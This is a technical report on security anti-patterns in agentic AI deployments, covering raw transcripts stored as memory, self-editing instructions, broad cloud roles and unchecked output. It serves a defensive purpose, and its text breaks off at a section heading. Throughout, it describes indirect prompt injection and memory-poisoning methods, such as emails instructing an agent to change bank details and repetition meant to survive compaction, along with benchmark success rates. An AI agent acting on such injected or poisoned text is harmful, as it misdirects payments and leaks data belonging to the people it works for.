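# Common security anti-patterns in agentic AI deployments: raw history as memory, self-modifying prompts, broad cloud roles and output injection

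## What a deployed agent is made of, and what counts as an anti-pattern

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, with tools the model can call and state it can keep from one run to the next. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent looks up a record, uses the result to pick its next action, and continues until it finishes the task or something halts it. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, write code, investigate security alerts and process paperwork. Most of these jobs involve reading text that outsiders wrote and then acting inside the company's own systems, and the security problems start with that combination.

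Teams that build agents tend to repeat the same four design mistakes. They save raw conversation as the agent's memory and let the agent rewrite its own instructions. They run it under a cloud identity that can do far more than any one task needs, and they pass whatever the model writes straight to a database, a browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). All four choices work in a demonstration, which is probably part of why they reach production.

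Definitions of "agent" vary, but one from security is useful here. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI red team at the Black Hat security conference, defines an agent as an application that feeds model output back into further model calls or uses authority that a user has delegated to it. Each of the four anti-patterns is a mistake about either where text goes (the first criterion) or what it can cause (the second).

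### One step of the loop

An accounts-payable assistant at a mid-sized manufacturer is a hypothetical but ordinary example. It reads suppliers' emails in a shared inbox and remembers preferences, such as a supplier's request to have payment notices sent to a second address. At the start of every session, the software loads a one-page instruction file written by the finance team. The assistant runs under a cloud role and answers questions about invoices by writing queries against the payments database.

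Suppose a supplier emails to ask when the company will pay invoice 2207. The agent software first assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at this step. The window contains the instruction file, descriptions of the available tools, any saved memories that look relevant, the earlier messages of the session and the supplier's email. AWS, the cloud provider, lists five ways content can enter an agent's context and recommends checking each one: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved external content and reads from memory.

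The model then returns text, which may include prose for a person and will include a request in a fixed format. The request names a tool and supplies its arguments, here the database tool and a query about invoice 2207. The model doesn't access the database directly, but it chooses the arguments, so Microsoft advises developers to treat them like input from an unknown web user.

The agent software then parses the request and runs it. The database receives the query and the credential of the assistant's execution role, but no record that a supplier's email shaped the query. The software adds the query result to the context window and calls the model again, and the model drafts a reply with the payment date.

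AWS's *Memory-augmented agents* describes a final step in which the agent stores updated goals, signals of success or failure, and structured responses for use in future tasks. The accounts-payable assistant might save one line about the supplier or the whole exchange, including the email.

Most deployments build these parts into a single application and don't expose them as independent services, according to *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). There are therefore fewer natural places for a check than a diagram of separate parts suggests, and a team has to add them on purpose.

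The loop itself makes checking harder. Lynch and Harang sort systems by autonomy. A simple application makes one model call. At level 1, the calls run in a fixed chain, and a designer knows the whole data flow in advance. At level 2, the chain branches, so the designer can still trace every path but can't predict which one a given input will take. At level 3, the paths can loop back, and their number grows exponentially. The accounts-payable assistant is at level 3. After any query it may run another, search the inbox or write to memory, so nobody can list in advance every tool call that a sentence from a supplier might influence.

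### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model has one input, a sequence of tokens (short fragments of text). The instruction file, the finance clerk's request and the supplier's email all go into that sequence. The software puts markers around each part to label its role, and developers train models to give more weight to the parts labeled as the system's or the user's. Trained models have a strong tendency to do this, but they don't always do it. A well-written database program sends a query separately from the values that fill it, so the database can't run a value as a command. No mainstream language model offers a comparable guarantee for its input.

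The markers don't supply one, since they are part of the sequence too. In a crude attack described by Lynch and Harang, a user types the closing marker himself, so the rest of his message appears to be outside the user's part. Software can strip markers from incoming text, but it can't strip out everything that reads like an instruction, because an instruction can be an ordinary sentence and a supplier's email is full of legitimate requests ("please resend", "please confirm").

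*Indirect prompt injection* follows from this. An outsider places instructions in content that the agent will later read, and the model acts on them. Lynch and Harang describe a shop assistant that looks products up in a catalogue. The attacker, who never talks to the assistant, gets a sentence into one catalogue entry. When a shopper later asks an ordinary question about that product, the software copies the entry into the context window, and the reply directs the shopper to the attacker's website.

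In the accounts-payable case, almost anyone could be the attacker, because the attack only requires sending an email to the inbox. The message contains a real-looking invoice and an instruction for automated systems to replace the supplier's bank details. If the model follows the instruction, it emits a tool call, the software runs the call, and the next payment goes to the wrong account. The sender can do this without a login to the payments database. Security engineers call the assistant a *confused deputy*, a program that has more privileges than the person directing it and is tricked into using them on that person's behalf. OWASP gives a similar example, in which an attacker steers an agent with database permissions into running queries the attacker could never run directly.

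Such an attempt often fails. Developers train models to ignore instructions of this kind, and filters catch some of the rest. But an attacker can send many emails, and a design that is safe only while the model behaves well depends entirely on its least predictable component. AWS argues on its security blog that infrastructure outside the model's reasoning should enforce access boundaries, because a model cannot reliably enforce them even when a developer tells it to respect them. Microsoft's *Manage agentic risk* traces the hijacking of agents to an unclear separation between data and instructions, which lets injected text redirect tool calls. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues for Microsoft's AI red team, rates indirect injection as potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because any system that consumes outside data is exposed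 to it and because it can lead to other failures.

AWS's *Design principles* for agent security states that "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." A trust boundary is a point where a system checks what crosses it. Untrusted text is therefore still untrusted after it passes through a model, even if the output looks fluent and official.

### What makes a design an anti-pattern

Educative's *Anti-Pattern Reference*, part of a course for software architects, defines anti-patterns as design choices that look reasonable in isolation and fail predictably at scale or under realistic conditions. For security purposes, it helps to narrow this to common choices that reliably cause harm and have a known better alternative. Without that last condition, the term would also cover unsolved problems.

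People often use "anti-pattern" loosely to mean a bug, a vulnerability or an attack. A *bug* is a departure from what the programmer intended, such as the accounts-payable assistant dropping the last digit of invoice numbers. A *vulnerability* is a specific weakness in a specific product that an attacker can exploit, and it usually gets a public identifier and a patch. An *attack* is something a person does, such as sending the email about the bank details. An anti-pattern can be present without a bug or an attacker. The assistant's code may do everything its author intended, while its design still gives a supplier a way to move money.

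PandasAI is a library that lets people ask questions about a table of data in plain language. A model turns each question into Python code, and the library runs the code on the host machine. Lynch and Harang showed that a crafted question could get an attacker's code to run there, a vulnerability identified as CVE-2024-12366. The anti-pattern is the design behind it, in which a program executes whatever the model writes with the host's own privileges. Any product that generates code can have this design, and patching PandasAI doesn't fix the others, so the anti-pattern can keep producing vulnerabilities for years.

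The word "reliably" in the definition applies only once hostile text has reached the model and the model has followed it. At that point, the design lets the attack cause harm. Many agents have all four flaws and have never come to harm. An assistant that read only documents written by its own finance team would be in much less danger from three of the four. A broad cloud role would still be a risk, because the model can issue a destructive call by mistake, and the role's permissions determine how much that call can destroy.

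### The four choices

The four anti-patterns have causes besides carelessness. Vendors recommend features that can lead to the first two, raw history as memory and self-modifying prompts. AWS says, in guidance citing a 2025 report by the research firm ISG, that the main barrier to success with AI is a "learning gap", meaning systems that can't adapt, remember context or improve. It lists keeping conversation history and learning from corrections among the marks of successful agents. A team in a hurry can do the first by saving everything and the second by giving the agent write access to its own instruction file. Broad permissions build up over time. AWS describes teams that add permissions each time an agent hits an access error and never remove them.

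| Design choice | Why teams make it | What authority it hands to outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Store raw conversation as long-term memory | It is the least work, it loses nothing, and users like an assistant that remembers | Influence over later sessions, long after the email that carried the text |
| Let the agent edit its own instructions | The agent picks up corrections without waiting for a developer | The standing of the company's own guidance, loaded at the start of every session |
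| Run the agent under a broad cloud role | Nobody knows in advance which calls it will need, and access errors stall the project | Every permission in the role, whether or not the current task needs it |
| Pass model output unchecked to other software | The model can write a working query or page at once, and its output usually looks well formed | The ability to write queries, markup or commands that another program will run |

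An outsider's words can influence an agent for longer if it has memory or edits its own instructions, and they can affect more data and systems if it has a broad role or its output goes unchecked. In the accounts-payable assistant, a saved email could reintroduce a false bank account next month, and an edited instruction file could make "use the new account" look like company policy. A broad role might give the assistant access to payroll files as well as invoices, and an unchecked query might change records that the assistant had only been asked to look up.

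Each of these anti-patterns has a better alternative, though not always an easy one. AWS's *Agent memory and state management* recommends classifying memory so that short-term session context stays out of long-term knowledge. People can review changes to an agent's instructions the same way they review code. Cloud platforms can issue credentials that last for minutes and cover a single task. Software can check the model's output against a fixed schema before anything runs it.

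### Where the existing catalogues put them

Most security catalogues list what goes wrong rather than the design choices that lead to it, so the four anti-patterns don't map neatly onto any of them. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 as the 2026 edition, comes closest on memory. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists ASI06 as "Memory & Context Poisoning", ASI05 as "Unexpected Code Execution" and ASI01 as "Agent Goal Hijack". ASI05 covers unchecked output when the receiving program is an interpreter or a shell. ASI01 describes what a successful injection achieves, however it arrived. OWASP's separate threat guide covers excessive permissions most fully. It warns that agents can inherit too many permissions from user sessions or service tokens, and that an agent can chain several properly restricted tools to do something the restrictions weren't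 designed to prevent.

OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, covers both chatbots and agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 version keeps prompt injection in first place and ranks excessive agency third. Improper output handling is last, down from fifth according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a guide to the changes from the software vendor Superblocks. That drop is little reassurance for teams that build agents, because the ranking covers every kind of application built on a language model. In many of those applications a person reads the output, but the accounts-payable assistant sends it to a database.

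Bryan and colleagues classify failures as either safety or security failures, and as either "novel" (found only in agents) or "existing" (found in earlier AI systems and made worse by agents). The existing security failures include memory poisoning, indirect injection, incorrect permissions, excessive agency, insufficient isolation and loss of data provenance. Most of the novel failures involve systems of several agents. The main dangers behind these anti-patterns were therefore known before agents arrived, according to Microsoft. The taxonomy has no named entry for an agent that edits its own instructions or for output that another program interprets as code.

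AWS is unusual in listing anti-patterns under that name. Its Well-Architected Agentic AI Lens is a long set of recommended practices, most of which come with a risk rating and a short list of common anti-patterns. Three of the four anti-patterns in this report have close counterparts in the Lens.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes exactly the broad cloud roles covered here. It warns against "assigning broad IAM policies" to agent roles "for convenience". IAM is the system that controls what each cloud identity may do, and the example given is a policy with a bare asterisk, which grants everything. For output, AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* warns against "passing raw agent-generated parameters directly to tools" without checking their type or range. It attributes this practice to the assumption that a model can't produce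 malformed output, so only user input needs checking.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against "storing raw, unvalidated user inputs directly into agent memory", which is close to the raw-history anti-pattern but narrower. The warning is about missing validation, so a team that filtered every message and then saved the full transcript would satisfy it. A transcript also contains the model's own replies, which AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* treats as a separate problem because a fact the model made up can persist once saved, and later sessions will build on it.

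Self-editing is harder to classify as a security anti-pattern, because the AWS argument against it is about reliability and doesn't involve an attacker. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* opens by warning that "runtime self-modification based on noisy feedback" makes a degrading agent worse, and it recommends that teams test changes offline before releasing them. AWS's *Appendix A*, which collects the ratings, lists AGENTREL05-BP02 as Medium risk and the practices on memory inputs, tool validation and least privilege as High.

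The Lens is stricter about prompts in general. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists "treating prompt changes as low-risk because they don't involve code changes" as an anti-pattern, and rates the practice High. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* asks for an owner, a version history and a test record for every prompt in production. Both practices seem to be written for human editors, and neither mentions an agent that does the editing. But an assistant that rewrites its instruction file mid-session without review still breaks those rules. AWS explicitly lists agents that can modify their own *permissions* as an anti-pattern, and it would be odd not to protect their instructions too.

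Lynch and Harang propose that a single pattern, which they call the "universal antipattern", underlies all of this. First, untrusted input enters a system. Then something open to adversarial manipulation, such as a language model, parses or alters that input. Finally, the system passes the result to a tool or plugin to act on. For the accounts-payable assistant, the steps are the supplier's email, the query the model writes after reading it, and the database call. Lynch and Harang also ask designers to consider which inputs an attacker can control, what lies downstream, and where the tools run.

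This description is too general to be an anti-pattern in the strict sense. It fits nearly every useful agent, including an accounts-payable assistant that acts on suppliers' emails, and there is no ready alternative. It works better as a way of tracing danger through a system, and the advice in the talk fits that use. Lynch and Harang tell designers to assume that injection will succeed, identify the sensitive actions among the tools, track data from untrusted sources, and ask for human approval more often as the risk rises. They add that most "AI" vulnerabilities need an ordinary software weakness downstream before they do damage. Broad roles and unchecked output are such weaknesses, and engineers knew how to deal with both long before language models.

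Memory turns the three steps into a loop, because whatever the assistant saves comes back later as input. Lynch and Harang's diagram of an agent's inputs and outputs shows conversation history and cross-session memory on both sides. One of their principles is "Once tainted, always untrusted". To follow it, the software must be able to identify, weeks later, which of its saved sentences came from a supplier.

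## Storing raw conversation as memory

The easiest way to give an agent a memory is to save every session in full and search the text later. But after a month, nobody reading the accounts-payable assistant's saved text can reliably tell which sentences came from the finance team and which from a supplier. As a result, private text can reach people who shouldn't see it, and hostile text can influence sessions that its author had no part in.

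### What a transcript contains

One session might contain a clerk's questions, a supplier's email, rows from the payments database, a page from the supplier's website and the assistant's own drafts. It might also contain a password that the clerk pasted in so the assistant could download a statement. tianpan.co's *Conversation History Is a Trust Boundary, Not a Text Blob*, a practitioner's blog post, lists seven sources of text in a typical agent's message log. It warns against giving text that users paste from elsewhere the same trust as text they type themselves. It also warns that the model's earlier replies may paraphrase a hostile document, so an outsider's claim can later look like the assistant's own reasoning.

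*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, describes one common way to make a transcript searchable. The software cuts the conversation into 512-character chunks and converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On every later turn, it finds the eight chunks closest in meaning to the user's message and adds them to the context window. In a long email, the line naming the sender can end up in one chunk and a request for bank details in another. The search can then return the request without the sender's name, unless a developer has copied the name onto every chunk.

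A log that records a role for each message can still record the wrong one. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. GitHub's security advisory *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) reports that when one OpenClaw session sent a message to another, the software saved it under the role "user" with no record of its origin. The receiving session could then treat an instruction from an internal process as if the owner had typed it. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.13.

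Storing raw conversation as memory loses the purpose of a statement as well as its author. A supplier might ask the company to use a second account for one order only. The request stays in the transcript after the order closes, and nothing marks it as expired. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between the authority to supply information and the authority to set rules for future behavior. A supplier may tell the assistant an invoice number but has no authority to decide how it handles future invoices, and a plain-text transcript doesn't mark the difference between these two kinds of statement.

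### Secrets that outlive their use

The clearest documented case of disclosure is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and message each other. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a misconfigured database that gave outsiders full read and write access to the platform's data. The exposed data included private messages between agents, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API tokens (keys that programs use to identify themselves). Fortune (2026) reported that some of the messages contained complete credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys. The database mistake was an ordinary one, but the damage spread to accounts outside Moltbook because agents had put keys into conversations and the platform had saved them.

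McKinsey had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an autonomous attack agent built by CodeWall broke into the production database of Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI platform, on February 28, 2026. In less than two hours, it reached 46.5 million plain-text chat messages on topics including strategy and mergers. If McKinsey had deleted old chats on a schedule, the same break-in would have exposed fewer of them.

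Secrets also leak through smaller files that agents keep for their own use. The security company Lakera found that when a user chooses to always allow a shell command, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves the exact command, including any key it contains, in a settings file inside the project folder. A developer who later publishes the folder as a software package may publish that file too.

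Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 of them included the settings file, and 33 files in 30 packages held live credentials. The file lists approvals, so this isn't strictly transcript storage, but the mistake is similar. The software needed to record what the user had approved, and it saved credentials as well.

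One user's text can also reach another user without a break-in. OpenClaw's *Session Management* explains that all direct messages share one session by default. If several people can message the agent, each person's private messages are visible to the others until the operator turns on isolation. OpenClaw also has tools that let an agent list and read past sessions. GitHub's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) warns that in some shared deployments these tools reached more sessions than operators intended. OpenClaw's documentation on its trust model says that users who don't trust each other should run separate installations. The defaults are reasonable for one person with one assistant, but a finance department that shares an assistant with its suppliers would have to change them.

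The same leak can occur inside a memory search. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments with synthetic users in which a search over a shared pool returned another user's entries. Giving each user a separate store blocked the leak, as did filtering entries by owner or checking each result's owner before the model read it. The last two work only if the software recorded the owner when it saved the text.

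Deleting a secret after it has been stored is difficult. Lin and colleagues point out that a single item may leave copies in dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes and audit records, so removing the visible entry can leave the others retrievable. Thorough deletion can also remove far more than the secret. Researchers tested LinEra, a system that also erases whatever it derived from a deleted source, on ten long conversations. When the system had summarized whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, because each summary depended on every turn the model was given when writing it. With summaries of four turns each, it erased 3.8%. Before the system rebuilt any memories, its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session-length summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short ones.

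### How an injection becomes a memory

Disclosure is about text getting out of memory. Memory poisoning starts with text getting in. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe an agent's memory as three parts: a store that persists between sessions, a write function that turns the current context into a memory update, and a retrieval function that selects stored entries for a given query. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) expresses the same process in two equations:

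M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In each session, the agent extracts something from the input, which includes the user's question and any attached document, and adds it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves entries from that memory, and the model uses them to answer a new question. An attacker who controls only a document attached in the first session can therefore change the answer to a question the attacker has never seen.

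When a team saves raw conversation, the write step copies its input into memory unchanged. Dash and colleagues say that an attacker has to trigger a write, control its content, and make sure the agent retrieves the entry later. With raw storage, anyone whose text enters a session can do the first two. Retrieval is harder because the context window has limited room, and most chunks in a large store are left out. But a supplier who wants a false account number to appear when someone asks about his invoices can put his company's name, "invoice" and "payment" in the same sentence as the number, without knowing the exact question.

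Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call this *cross-session stored prompt injection*. They compare it to stored cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which someone posts a comment containing a script, the site saves it, and each later visitor's browser runs it. The agent version has four stages. Hostile text enters a session (injection), some form of it survives in saved state (persistence), the software loads it into a later context window (incorporation), and it changes what the agent does (activation). The attack can still work if the saved state preserves the text's influence but not its original wording.

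A web developer can encode a comment so that the browser displays any script in it without running it. That remedy doesn't work for an agent's memories, because they are useful only if the model reads and acts on them.

Xie and colleagues tested all four stages on an agent similar to OpenClaw, with 486 cases and five models. On average, 41.9% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. When nothing got saved, the model had usually refused outright. When a saved entry never reached a later session, the agent had usually not searched its memory.

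Wang and colleagues measure separately whether an agent saves a rule and whether it later follows that rule. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents followed saved rules that came from outside content in 59.38% to 76.39% of later tasks. In the first session, the researchers explicitly ask the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which makes it more likely to save the rule. The range therefore measures how often agents follow a bad rule once it is saved, not the chance that a random email will succeed.

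### Four write channels

Many agents save selected text instead of the whole conversation. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which this happens and classify each by what starts the write and what determines its content.

The most direct way to add something to an agent's memory is to tell the agent to remember it. This feature is meant for users, but a sentence injected into a supplier's email can trigger it too.

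When a developer's system prompt tells the agent to save relevant or important information, the agent can store content without being asked to. The model applies this standing policy to every incoming document. Dash and colleagues found wording of this kind in OpenClaw. An attacker can exploit the policy without giving any order, because a false statement about a supplier's bank account looks like a fact an accounts-payable assistant should keep.

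Compaction happens when the context window fills up or a session ends. The software prompts the model to summarize the history and saves the result, so what gets saved depends on what the model treats as important.

The last channel is the agent's saved skills. After the agent completes an unfamiliar task or recovers from an error, it saves the steps as a skill for next time. If one of those steps came from an outsider's document, the skill can include it.

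Dash and colleagues find nine vulnerabilities underlying the channels: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. The model fails to separate instructions from data and fails to track sources. When a clerk's message and a supplier's email are in the same context window, the model can't reliably tell which one a claim came from. The two prompt vulnerabilities are vague policies for writing to memory and compaction prompts that typically don't ask the model to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones.

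In the software, all sources share one context, and usually nothing checks the entries the model decides to save before they are stored. Long documents use up the context window, so an attacker can also influence when compaction happens. For example, a supplier could send an attachment long enough to trigger a summary while the supplier's text is still in the context. The remaining two vulnerabilities affect only skills, which the agent may save without inspection and then reinforce through its own revisions.

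### Why summarizing doesn't remove the problem

Keeping only summaries instead of raw transcripts reduces the amount of stored text, and a summary may well omit a pasted password. But the summarizer reads the same mixture of sources, and it can remove the signs that would have made a person suspicious.

Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. One of Dash and colleagues' attacks exploits this by repeating a claim at least three times so that compaction will keep it. A supplier's attachment could do the same by mentioning a new bank account in the cover note, a footnote and the payment terms, phrased differently each time. After compaction, the memory might read "Supplier's current account ends in 4410", with no record of the repetition or of the unverified attachment the claim came from.

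Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers examined the agent's behavior in a new one. The saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on them less. Even without an attacker, a clerk who says "I think they've changed banks" could find the next month that the assistant treats the change as fact.

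### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how often memory poisoning works. In each case, an agent performs an ordinary task, such as reading a file or handling email, with one hostile passage in the material. They tested OpenClaw and HERMES, a Nous Research agent that can write its own skills. Both ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with default system prompts and memory settings.

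After each task, a second language model, the judge, checked whether any saved entry contained the attacker's instruction. If one did, the agent received a related question in a new session, and the judge checked whether the response reflected the instruction. Dash and colleagues found that a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with human annotations.

The cases cover six kinds of attack. An explicit command tells the agent to save something. A conditional command tells it to save something once the user gives a natural reply such as "yes". A compaction attack relies on repetition, as above. The other three contain no command. They are a plausible false fact, a fabricated record of a successful past task, and a task whose steps the agent will turn into a skill. Each kind has 600 cases except the skill attack, which has 240 and ran only on HERMES because OpenClaw didn't have that channel.

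| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later influence, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later influence, if saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Fabricated past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
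| Malicious step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average of attack types | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The influence columns count only cases in which the write succeeded, so the chance that an attack works across both sessions is the write success rate multiplied by the influence rate. For a conditional command, that is 0.6789 × 0.1379, or about 9.4%, on OpenClaw and 0.7600 × 0.9276, or about 70.5%, on HERMES. The attack works more than seven times as often on HERMES, even though the two agents have similar write success rates. Averaging the same calculation across all attack types gives roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

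Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in writes mainly to policy. HERMES saves information more freely and compacts memory at 2,200 characters. The effect of a permissive policy is clearest with the plausible false fact, which contains no command and is saved only if the model decides it is worth keeping. OpenClaw saved it in 8.33% of cases and HERMES in 64.50%.

The difference in later influence seems to come from how each agent loads its memories. HERMES puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present even if no one asks about it. OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool, so an entry can go unread. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests, where entries in places the software always loads reached the later context every time, while entries that depended on a search reached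 it about half the time.

This explanation is plausible, but MPBench doesn't prove it, because the benchmark compares two complete products with different prompts and tools. A cleaner test would change one setting at a time on the same agent. OpenClaw's low figure also isn't purely a security gain, since an agent that rarely searches its memory will sometimes overlook legitimate preferences too. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that the features that make memory useful also make it easier to poison.

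### Whether detectors catch it

Many teams already run a detector that scans incoming text for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors on MPBench, using 2,997 benign examples to measure false alarms. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model. It caught 67.67% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.00% of benign examples.

The others did considerably worse. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, almost never raised a false alarm but caught only 38.33% of attacks. CommandSans caught 52.33% of attacks but also flagged 45.00% of the benign examples. DataFilter flagged 53.33% of the benign examples and only 23.00% of attacks, which would make it useless for this purpose.

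PromptArmor detected 84.44% of attacks with explicit instructions or similar markers but only 42.50% of those without, a large difference that its average doesn't show. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.60%. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning data nearly eliminated the gap between its detection rates for the two groups, which were then 48.33% and 46.66%. But it still missed more than half of the attacks in each group, and its false alarm rate rose to 5.33%.

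A better classifier won't easily fix the weak results on attacks without instructions. A false statement about a supplier's bank account can have normal grammar and tone, so a detector can't tell from the email that it's false, and someone has to check the supplier's record.

Results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that scanning prompts isn't enough. The four open-source detectors they tested, including PIGuard, caught 0.0% to 14.8% of attacks when the text first arrived and 0.4% to 36.2% when the saved version reappeared in a later session. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from MPBench because the attacks differ. Still, a second scan at retrieval seems worthwhile, since PIGuard did much better then than on arrival.

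### How far the numbers apply

Dash and colleagues name two limits of their study, the first being that they used one model for both agents. This probably matters a lot, because in the online-shopping cases that Xie and colleagues ran on the same agent, one model saved the hostile content in 37.0% of attempts and another in 97.5%. A company using a different model from GPT-OSS-120B could see rates well above or below those in MPBench.

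The benchmark's other limit is how it delivered the hostile text. For email, Slack and web browsing, it placed the text in a labeled block next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the text through a tool and might get no such warning. The warning should make attacks less successful, but ensuring that the agent always receives the text should make them more successful, so it's unclear whether the results overstate or understate how often attacks would succeed in a real deployment.

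The cases are also limited because a language model made them by filling in templates for each attack type. A real attacker can study one company's process and keep adjusting the message. The MPBench figures are most useful for comparing designs, and the large gaps between HERMES and OpenClaw are more informative than any single percentage.

### What to save instead

The easiest change is to narrow the write policy. The finance team can list what the accounts-payable assistant may save, such as a supplier's preferred contact and invoice format, instead of telling it to save anything important. Bank details should be kept off the list and in the supplier database, where a change can require approval.

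A list written in a prompt works only if the model obeys it, so software should check each entry before storing it and attach the source, owner and expiry date. Dash and colleagues recommend recording provenance when an entry is written, so that later searches can give less weight to untrusted sources or exclude them. Lin and colleagues add that authorization should come from a policy check that authenticates the source, because an approval flag inside the entry is not proof of approval.

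Judging information by its provenance can backfire when most useful information comes from outsiders. Lin and colleagues cite work in which stronger penalties on low-trust sources improved accuracy against false claims but could also exclude legitimate evidence. An accounts-payable assistant, for example, needs information from suppliers. It can save "the supplier asked on March 3 for notices at a second address" as a claim with a sender and a date, and look up the official record before acting on it.

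The company may still need full transcripts for audits or debugging. It can keep them in a separate log that the agent can't search, remove credentials before saving, and delete old sessions on a schedule.

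## What poisoned memory does in later sessions

Instead of saving transcripts, a team can use a memory system that keeps only facts extracted from each session. This seems safer, but how much safer depends mostly on what the system returns when the agent searches it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting hostile text once and observing the agent over many later sessions. MPBench, the benchmark from Dash and colleagues, mainly compared kinds of attack.

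### One poisoned result and many later tasks

MemoryDojo contains 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that one agent carries out in order. Each task runs in a separate session with a fresh context window, so only the agent's memory and the state of its simulated applications carry over. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the remaining 31 repeat the mixed tasks after filling the memory with older conversations. The longest trajectories have 60 sessions.

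In most runs, the researchers add hostile text to one tool result in the first session, and the attacker does nothing after that. The attacker wants the agent to take one specific action in later tasks, which in the banking domain is a $10 transfer to the attacker's account.

Yang and colleagues follow the text through three stages. It counts as *saved* if the memory contains it after the first session, whether word for word, in a paraphrase or in part. *Retrieved* is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns at least one entry carrying the text. *Acted on* is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, on the single-domain trajectories:

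| Memory system | What a search returns | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions, plus linked notes | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
| Memora | Extracted facts, plus the sessions they came from | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |
| Letta | A core block that is always present, plus search results | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
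| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
| Graphiti | Facts about relations between people and things | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |

### What the search returns

The last column is the product of the two before it, which is about 21% for A-MEM (0.8984 × 0.2339) and about 7.8% for Graphiti (0.3343 × 0.2321). Both systems saved the hostile text almost every time, and when the search returned it, the model acted on it at nearly the same rate. So almost all of the difference between them comes from how often the search returned the text.

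Graphiti stores the full session and the relations it extracts, but its search returns only the relations. A relation such as "supplier sent invoice 2207" has little room for an instruction. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

Memora also extracts facts, but it did almost as badly as A-MEM. It can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the session the fact came from and return that session too, including any hostile text. Extracting facts may therefore help very little if the agent can also read the original conversation.

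Only Mem0 kept much of the text out of its store. It uses a language model to extract facts, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this step may drop some of the text. Mem0's agent was also less likely to act on the text when it was retrieved, perhaps because the extraction had changed the wording.

Extraction is much weaker protection when the hostile text is itself a false fact. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested agents with five memory systems, including Mem0, by sending them hostile emails and calendar invitations. Many of the messages made a polite request or stated something false, such as that a colleague's address had changed. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which both rewrite text before saving it, ever failed to save the attack, and the five systems still saved it about 98% of the time on average.

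MemoryDojo also can't separate the effect of the form of what a system returns from the effect of the amount. A-MEM returned up to five notes, each of which could hold much of a session, while Graphiti returned up to ten short facts. Graphiti's advantage seems fairly robust, though, since the agent acted on the text least often with Graphiti under all four models that Yang and colleagues tried.

### When the attacker knows the memory system

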